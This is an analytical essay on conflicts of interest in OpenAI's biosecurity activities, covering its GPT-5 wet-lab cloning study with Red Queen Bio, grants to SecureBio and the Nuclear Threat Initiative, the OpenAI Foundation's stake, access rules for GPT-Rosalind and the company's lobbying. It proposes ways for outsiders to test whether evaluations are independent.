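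GPT-5 proposed eight to ten changes to a standard procedure in each of five rounds. Scientists tested them, counted the successful bacterial colonies and gave the model the best results before the next round. GPT-5 also proposed 13 changes to a later step, in which the bacteria take up the DNA. The best combination produced 79 times as many correct copies as the original procedure from the same amount of DNA, according to OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025).

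Most of that gain came from a simple change in how scientists handled the bacteria, which improved the result about 36-fold on its own. The more original idea, a new combination of proteins to help the DNA join, improved it 2.6-fold. OpenAI disclosed that it measured each variation only once in the first screens, and that many of the best ones did less well when the scientists retested them. The final result held up in three independent experiments. OpenAI also said it didn't expect the new joining method to compete with the standard one for most purposes. Miles Wang, an OpenAI researcher, said the work was "not a foundational breakthrough in molecular biology", according to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025).

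OpenAI was less open about its partner. In the post, it called Red Queen Bio "a biosecurity start-up" but didn't mention that it had led the startup's first funding round. Axios, which OpenAI had given the story first, didn't mention the investment either. OpenAI hadn't hidden the investment, which Seetharaman had reported in November along with the executives' personal stakes. But someone who read only about the experiment would probably have taken Red Queen Bio for an outside partner.

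Both companies could gain from an impressive result. OpenAI could show that its model was useful to scientists, and Red Queen Bio's business looks more important and more practical when AI proves good at biology. But OpenAI also said it used the test to inform its assessments of biosecurity risk, and there it might prefer a low score, which would let it release models with fewer restrictions. The high score suggests that nobody was trying to make GPT-5 look harmless, but the result could still be exaggerated. A laboratory with no stake in OpenAI could resolve much of this doubt by repeating the comparison.

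Red Queen Bio had already drawn public criticism for a different reason. In November 2025, two days after the startup launched, a critic warned on social media that it was automating equipment that could make viruses, and that OpenAI or its models might get access to that equipment. The post had nearly half a million views. Co-founder Hannu Rajaniemi called the post inaccurate. He said the company used AI to develop countermeasures in safe model systems, and that he too was very concerned about AI directly controlling automated laboratories.

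The critic complained that Rajaniemi never said whether the company had equipment that could produce viruses or planned to make any. According to the critic, people close to the company had confirmed that its equipment could produce viruses but said this was normal for a biology laboratory. Others defended Rajaniemi, arguing that the accusations were speculative and that a company needn't answer every hostile question.

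The December test gave outsiders some of the detail the critic had wanted. Red Queen Bio and another company, Robot on Rails, had built a robot that could read a cloning procedure in plain English and carry it out. It ran one of GPT-5's procedures and improved the result by nearly as much as human scientists did, but produced about a tenth as many colonies. The demonstration was limited and used harmless DNA. Still, a company that worries about AI controlling laboratories was helping to build part of what AI would need to do so, and it should explain which controls it would keep in place.

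### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's praise and its grant

The case that funding compromised NTI is weaker because it rests mainly on timing. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, NTI's consultant Teran called its safeguards an "industry-leading example". In August 2026, OpenAI chose NTI for the grant on sharing information between countries.

That sequence alone isn't evidence of influence. Teran gave reasons for her praise, such as OpenAI's decision to take precautions before it had proof of danger. She also asked how hard the safeguards would be to bypass and how quickly OpenAI would detect misuse. NTI won its grant in competition with hundreds of other applicants, and it has worked on biological threats for years, which is enough to explain why a funder would choose it.

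The grant matters more now because NTI is helping shape how evaluators test models. NTI (2026) says it runs a working group with the Chinese organization Concordia AI for people who conduct biological evaluations in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. SecureBio gives the group technical advice. The group wants to make results easier to compare, since different methods can make findings about the same model look inconsistent. Two recipients of money from OpenAI or its Foundation are therefore helping evaluators decide how to interpret tests of OpenAI's models. The group's international membership gives some protection, but it should disclose its members' funding along with any recommendations it publishes.

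### What medicine has measured

Medical researchers have studied a similar conflict on a much larger scale. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, an organization that combines the results of medical research. The papers compared drug and medical device studies sponsored by the manufacturers with studies that had other funding.

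Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independently funded ones to find that the product worked (plausible range 1.19 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the independently funded studies reached a favorable conclusion, about two-thirds of the sponsored ones would. The evidence on side effects was too uncertain to show whether the two groups differed. Sponsored studies also had conclusions that matched their own results less often. Standard checks of research quality didn't explain the pattern, because sponsored studies scored about as well as the others or better.

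The last two findings are the most relevant to AI. A sponsored study can use sound methods and still describe its results too favorably. SecureBio's rules mostly protect its methods and its right to publish. They do less to prevent a summary that is slightly more favorable than the scores justify.

The medical figures don't show how biased an AI evaluation is. Companies may sponsor studies of products that already look promising, which would produce some of the difference without any bias. Drug companies also often design the studies they pay for and choose which treatment to compare their product with, while SecureBio chooses its own methods. The OpenAI Foundation's grant is even less comparable, because it pays a different team for different work. The comparison fits OpenAI's payments for evaluations better, and it fits Red Queen Bio best, because there the sponsor took part in the research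 and owned a share of its partner.

AI evaluators are in one way more dependent on developers than medical researchers are on drug companies. Nobody can test an unreleased AI model without the developer's help, whereas a university can usually buy a drug once it is on sale and run its own trial. There are also still too few independently funded AI evaluations to compare with developer-funded ones, as Cochrane did with drug studies.

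### How outsiders could test for independence

Readers can most easily check whether each publication discloses the relevant funding. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), says evaluators should at least signal possible conflicts of interest when they report results. SecureBio's disclosures should include the detection grant and any payment for the evaluation itself. OpenAI's post about GPT-5 would not have met this standard, but one sentence about the company's investment would have fixed that. NTI could mention its grant whenever it comments on OpenAI's safeguards.

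Researchers could also copy Cochrane's check of whether conclusions match results. SecureBio runs many of the same tests on models from several companies, so researchers could remove the names from its reports and ask biosecurity experts to write their own conclusions from the scores. It would be a warning sign if SecureBio's published wording was consistently milder than the experts' for OpenAI's models, but not for models from companies that don't fund it. A few reports wouldn't be enough, because a difference in one or two could easily be chance.

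Another evaluator could repeat the most important tests without funding from the developer. It would have to use the same questions, settings and version of the model, because otherwise any difference in results could come from differences in method. Government testing bodies are well placed to do this.

The developers' behavior is also worth watching. Evaluators could publish how many days of access they received and whether they could test a version without safeguards. SecureBio already promises to report its access for each assessment, so a sudden cut in access after a critical report would be visible. The Foundation's decision whether to renew the detection grant will also be informative, especially if SecureBio publishes a harsh evaluation shortly before. The Foundation could refuse for an ordinary reason, such as missed targets, so it should set its renewal criteria in advance and publish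 them.

Even with these checks, a developer could still choose who examines its models. The head of SecureBio's detection team wants governments to require evaluations. He expects official rules on payments, disclosure and recusal to follow, but doubts they would forbid a grant like his. Pooled funding with independent selection could pay for the work, but without a legal right of access, evaluators who published a damning report could not expect to test the next model.

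## Whether commercial and political interests distort the work

Even if evaluators had a legal right to test every model, OpenAI would still have conflicts of interest. It sells models that may increase biological risk and owns part of two companies that plan to sell protection against it. The Foundation that pays for defenses got its wealth from OpenAI. OpenAI also decides which defenders can use its best biology models, while lobbying governments over how strictly to regulate those models.

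These conflicts of interest are easy to document, but there is much less evidence that any of them has led to bias. To show bias, someone would have to find a decision that a funder without the conflict would probably have made differently.

### Selling both the risk and the remedy

In its June 2025 warning about biological weapons, OpenAI also predicted that safety and security services "will pencil out for investors" and that research on AI and biosecurity would offer "fertile ground" for startups. By November it had backed Valthos and Red Queen Bio.

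If governments and hospitals become more afraid of AI-made pathogens, they will probably buy more from companies like these, and OpenAI's shares in them will gain value. OpenAI could therefore profit from exaggerating the danger. But it has a far bigger interest in playing it down, because it makes most of its money from its models.

If OpenAI had supplied all $45 million that the two startups raised, and its stakes later grew a hundredfold, they would be worth $4.5 billion. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* reports that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, so the stakes would equal about 0.5% of that valuation. A rule that delayed one major model could plausibly cost the company more than $4.5 billion.

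OpenAI hasn't behaved like a company that exaggerates a threat to sell defenses against it. Three months before its first biosecurity investment became public, it treated ChatGPT agent as High capability without proof that it was, and accepted the extra restrictions on its own product. Sam Altman and the board member Nicole Seligman may have different incentives, because a holding in Red Queen Bio that is trivial for OpenAI may matter more to an individual. OpenAI says they stayed out of the decision to invest, but they can still influence how the company describes biological risk.

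AI developers can also profit from government contracts, such as the $200 million Defense Department pilot that Buntz mentions. Even if OpenAI received all of that money in 2026, it would be about 0.6% of the $35 billion in revenue the company had forecast for the year. Denar.mk's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*, a Macedonian report, takes the forecast from Bloomberg News.

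Goodwill in Washington could be worth much more than the contracts. In May 2026, Axios (2026) interviewed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and summarized his view that companies need "light regs, contracts" and the government needs AI systems. Lehane thought a new public-private hybrid might be needed to manage both. A company that helps the government prepare for pandemics is in a better position to ask for the rules it wants.

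The best reply to concerns about profit is that businesses routinely make money from protecting people. Vaccine makers do, and few people think they should work for free. Private investors can also provide far more money than charities. This reply is convincing as long as someone other than the seller judges how large the danger is. With AI and biology, governments and investors still depend heavily on developers' own tests.

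OpenAI could make bias easier to detect by publishing the size of its stake in each startup, any payments between them, and its executives' holdings. Outsiders could then compare its warnings with its test results. Warnings that grew stronger just before one of the startups tried to raise money, without new evidence of danger, would be suspicious.

### The Foundation's stake in OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with an interest in OpenAI worth about $167 billion, which made it the largest American charity by estimated assets. These figures come from a tax filing obtained by the *New York Times*, whose report is excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $140.2 billion of that interest was equity and $26.8 billion was rights to more shares. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held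 About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) notes that the Foundation also controls the company.

OpenAI said in October 2025 that the Foundation's stake was about 26%, not counting the share rights. The stake has probably shrunk since, because OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at the $852 billion valuation. If OpenAI issued new shares for all of that money and the Foundation bought none, the stake would have fallen to about 22%.

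Almost everything the Foundation can give away therefore depends on OpenAI's value. According to Denar.mk, OpenAI is seeking new money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after earlier aiming for $1.4 trillion. The lower valuation reduces the value of a 22% stake by $33 billion, more than the Foundation's $25 billion commitment. OpenAI also needs investors to keep investing. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the company is on track to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year and another $40 billion in 2027. The shares are also harder to sell while OpenAI remains private, and SmartAsset cites reporting that Altman thinks a public offering is unlikely before 2027.

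A charity in this position has a reason to avoid grants that could slow OpenAI's growth. It might fund wastewater testing but turn down a group that campaigns to delay dangerous models. The conflict is stronger because the Foundation also controls OpenAI. If the directors delayed a model for safety reasons and OpenAI's value fell by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $16.7 billion on its end-of-2025 holdings, more than 900 times its grant to SecureBio.

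The OpenAI Foundation and the OpenAI company have almost identical boards, so when their interests differ, most of the people deciding would have duties to both. When OpenAI invested in Red Queen Bio, the people with personal stakes stepped aside. That can't work here, because almost nobody would be left to decide if everyone who sits on both boards stepped aside. The Foundation would need several directors who have no seat at the company and own no OpenAI shares, and a published rule that those directors make these decisions.

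The Foundation's staff also have ties to OpenAI. Three of the five leaders whose appointments Taylor announced in March 2026 had worked there: Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the resilience program; Anna Makanju, a former vice president; and Jeff Arnold, the director of operations. They bring useful knowledge of AI, but they may still own OpenAI shares. Jacob Trefethen, who leads the medical research program, came from Coefficient Giving.

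There are two good replies. First, a catastrophe involving AI would probably hurt OpenAI's value badly, so even a selfish owner would want to prevent it. Second, the Foundation's grants are still tiny compared with its wealth. It approved $1 billion in grants over eight months of 2026 and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report. The $1 billion is about 0.6% of the Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025. If those holdings lost 90% of their value, it could still afford $1 billion a year for 16 years, though it couldn't meet its full $25 billion commitment.

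The one biodefense grant that outsiders can examine is also evidence against bias, because the Foundation approved the money for SecureBio after SecureBio's evaluators had criticized GPT-5.5. Funding people who want OpenAI to release models more slowly would be stronger evidence. The Foundation could help by disclosing its complete grant list, its rules for directors, and whether the staff who choose grants own OpenAI shares.

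### Whether the money favors defenses that use AI

A company that sells AI models may see every problem as one that AI can solve. It also gains when defenders get used to its products, and credits for using its models are cheaper for it to give than cash. Funding masks, ventilation or stockpiles brings it none of these benefits. The table sorts the known support from OpenAI and its Foundation by how much it depends on AI models.

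| Recipient | Form of support | Role of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Valthos | Company investment | Central: it makes AI software to detect threats |
| Red Queen Bio | Company investment | Central: it uses leading models to prepare countermeasures |
| SecureBio Detection | Foundation grant | Secondary: most of the planned improvement comes from transport, automation and sequencing |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | Company grant and credits | It studies the sharing of information about AI models |
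| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | Company credits and model access | Central: the credits pay for computing and model use |
| First Rosalind Biodefense partners | Sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind | Central to the support, though the partners also do other work |

None of this money goes mainly to masks, cleaner air or stockpiles. Rosalind Biodefense accepts proposals on masks and cleaner air, but successful applicants would get access to an AI model rather than equipment.

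That pattern could reflect bias, but it could also arise innocently because the company is offering what nobody else can. A sponsorship program for an AI model will inevitably support projects that use the model, so counting those projects as evidence of bias would be circular.

The innocent explanation doesn't cover the Foundation's cash, since a dollar from the Foundation buys as many respirators as a dollar from anyone else, so its grants are a much better test. Its 2025 grants don't help, because $40.5 million of the roughly $41 million it gave that year went to 208 community organizations, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, which leaves only the grant to SecureBio to examine.

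Coefficient Giving is a useful comparison because it funds biosecurity but doesn't sell AI models. Its *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists affordable respirators for essential workers and germicidal light alongside metagenomic sequencing. The Foundation's one known choice was to back SecureBio's sequencing, which Coefficient Giving had already funded.

Unlike the Foundation, Coefficient Giving has also funded ProEquip, which works on stockpiling respirators for people who run critical infrastructure, and Blueprint Biosecurity, which develops protective equipment and ways to disinfect air. It has suggested very simple projects too, such as making air cleaners with household textiles instead of standard filters, or testing whether saltwater nasal sprays reduce the amount of virus a person carries. Projects like these exist and need money, so a lack of good applicants wouldn't easily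 explain why the Foundation hasn't funded any.

Zaremba's program may have funded such equipment, since he named it as a priority and most of the program's grants remain hard to trace. If the full list of grants includes equipment, the suspicion of bias will be much weaker. If it includes many AI projects and no equipment, the Foundation will have failed to follow its own stated priorities, and bias would be a reasonable explanation.

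A list of winners alone wouldn't be enough to show bias, because the Foundation can't fund projects nobody proposes. It could also publish how many applications it received for each kind of defense, how many it funded, and how reviewers scored them. If equipment projects scored as well as AI projects but were funded less often, that would be good evidence of bias. Rosalind Biodefense could publish similar figures, though its applicants already know they are asking for an AI model.

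### Who counts as a trusted defender

OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind to "select" American and allied government partners, but it has not said which governments count as allied. An outbreak may begin in a country whose health ministry doesn't qualify. That country's universities and nonprofits can still apply for sponsored access, but they may lack the ministry's case records and its authority to act.

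Giving every government access would be reckless, because a model that helps design countermeasures could also help a state weapons program. The US government hadn't set up its own process, so OpenAI can reasonably say that someone had to decide which governments got access.

OpenAI has a conflict of interest because it may also want to sell to some of the governments whose applications it reviews. It could approve a large defense department faster than a small health agency, or avoid an applicant whose inclusion would anger officials in Washington. It could also be slow to cut off an important customer after a security lapse. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has done any of these things, but rejected applicants get little explanation, so such bias could be hard to notice.

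OpenAI could publish how many applications it receives and approves, and how many approvals it revokes, grouped by region and type of organization, without naming anyone. It could also say how long approval takes and whether the staff who decide have sales targets. Large differences between customers and non-customers with similar security would suggest bias. However, some government applications are too sensitive to discuss in public.

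Statistics wouldn't give a rejected health agency a way to appeal. An independent body could provide one by certifying which organizations are qualified defenders. OpenAI would then need a specific security reason to refuse a certified organization. California's SB 813 would set up a similar process for organizations that assess AI risks. OpenAI has endorsed that bill, so it already accepts that a public process can decide who is qualified to examine AI.

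### Resilience as an argument about rules

If vaccines, screening and masks can limit the harm from misuse, a developer can argue that governments have less reason to restrict its models. OpenAI has a strong commercial interest in broad access. Its *Pacing our model development* describes a "flywheel" in which wide use creates scale and new businesses, these pay for more computing and research, and the result is better models for more people.

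Lehane (2025) argued in *To get AI right, it should be a right* that access to AI should be a right, for economic and civic reasons. When G7 leaders later discussed common AI standards with the companies, Lehane presented safety standards partly as a way to keep access open. He told reporters he hoped they would help ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", according to Semafor's *AI CEOs talk global standards at G7*.

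Broad access could also make people safer. Defenders could use a new model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get an equally good one. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls this period a "defenders window". Wide use can also reveal faults that a developer missed in its own tests and can correct in the next version.

David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI before he resigned, rejects the practice of learning from releases. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports his argument that the company fixes problems only after they appear. He wants AI developers to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, where safety experts plan for failures and build in backups.

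His criticism is especially relevant to biology. A software company can often send out a fix within days, but most biological defenses take far longer to put in place. If everyone gets a dangerous model at once, attackers can start using it while defenders are still building. Developers can instead give defenders a head start through trusted access.

OpenAI seems to agree about biology. It wrote in 2025 that "we don't think it's acceptable to wait and see" whether a biological attack happens before choosing safeguards. It also requires vetting for access to GPT-Rosalind. Whatever OpenAI says about broad access in general, it hasn't used its biodefense grants to justify giving the public its least restricted biology models.

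OpenAI also did not present resilience as a substitute for regulation. In its policy agenda of June 3, 2026, OpenAI (2026) listed resilience as one of five principles, along with democratization, which it defined as resisting the concentration of power. On the same day, it proposed a federal framework that would build on state safety laws, strengthen the US government body that tests AI, and add a resilience plan, according to MLex's *OpenAI says democratic governments need to determine AI safeguards* (2026).

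By September, OpenAI wanted more binding rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements and said development should slow if it couldn't otherwise meet certain safety standards. He acknowledged that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules", and wanted democratically accountable standards and independent checks instead. He endorsed four California bills that had already passed the legislature, including some that OpenAI hadn't supported before. He said the company had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities.

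The endorsement is evidence against the view that OpenAI uses resilience only to argue for lighter rules, but it's weaker than it first appears. The bill most relevant to biology, AB 1864, would require companies that make DNA or benchtop synthesis machines to follow federal screening standards. It would probably do a lot of good, but companies other than OpenAI would bear the cost. As Lehane describes them, SB 813 and AB 1405 would set up systems for independent assessors and auditors without requiring OpenAI to hire one. The fourth bill, SB 1119, would impose duties on companion chatbots used by children, which have little to do with biodefense.

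The national rules could cost OpenAI much more, since they would include common tests, independent assessments and incident reports. Lehane said OpenAI expected to support bills that materially improved safety, but he didn't endorse a particular one in Congress. He also wanted the rules to apply only to the few laboratories with the most capable models, and not to be used to restrict open-weight models. Those limits would spare small developers needless work, but they would also leave society relying on outside defenses when downloadable models catch up.

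OpenAI's earlier support for the Illinois bill limiting developers' liability for mass harms makes its position harder to judge. Safety rules and limited liability are compatible, and a company might sincerely want both. But the combination would also give OpenAI predictable duties and protect it from some of the cost if the rules failed to prevent harm.

Some critics distrust the argument because of who makes it. *The "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight* (Lapowsky) describes how Lehane helped Airbnb resist local housing rules and set up a political fund for the cryptocurrency industry before he joined OpenAI. That history is a reason to check his claims carefully, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. People outside the companies make similar arguments. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026), written for the research organization RAND, argues that resilience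 and risk management should both be central to a country's AI strategy.

OpenAI also funds people who work on AI policy. Its August grants, including the one to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, came from a call for proposals in one of its policy documents. Chalfant (2026) reports in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* that recipients included the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the center-left Progressive Policy Institute. The grants were small and went to groups with different politics, so it is unlikely that OpenAI bought a particular conclusion. Still, a think tank that hopes for another grant may be reluctant to recommend rules OpenAI opposes, so it should disclose the funding whenever it comments on such rules.

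OpenAI's private lobbying would be the most useful thing for it to disclose. Companies can support a bill in public while asking legislators to weaken it. If OpenAI published the amendments it requests, outsiders could see whether it asks for weaker limits on its models and cites biodefense spending as the reason.
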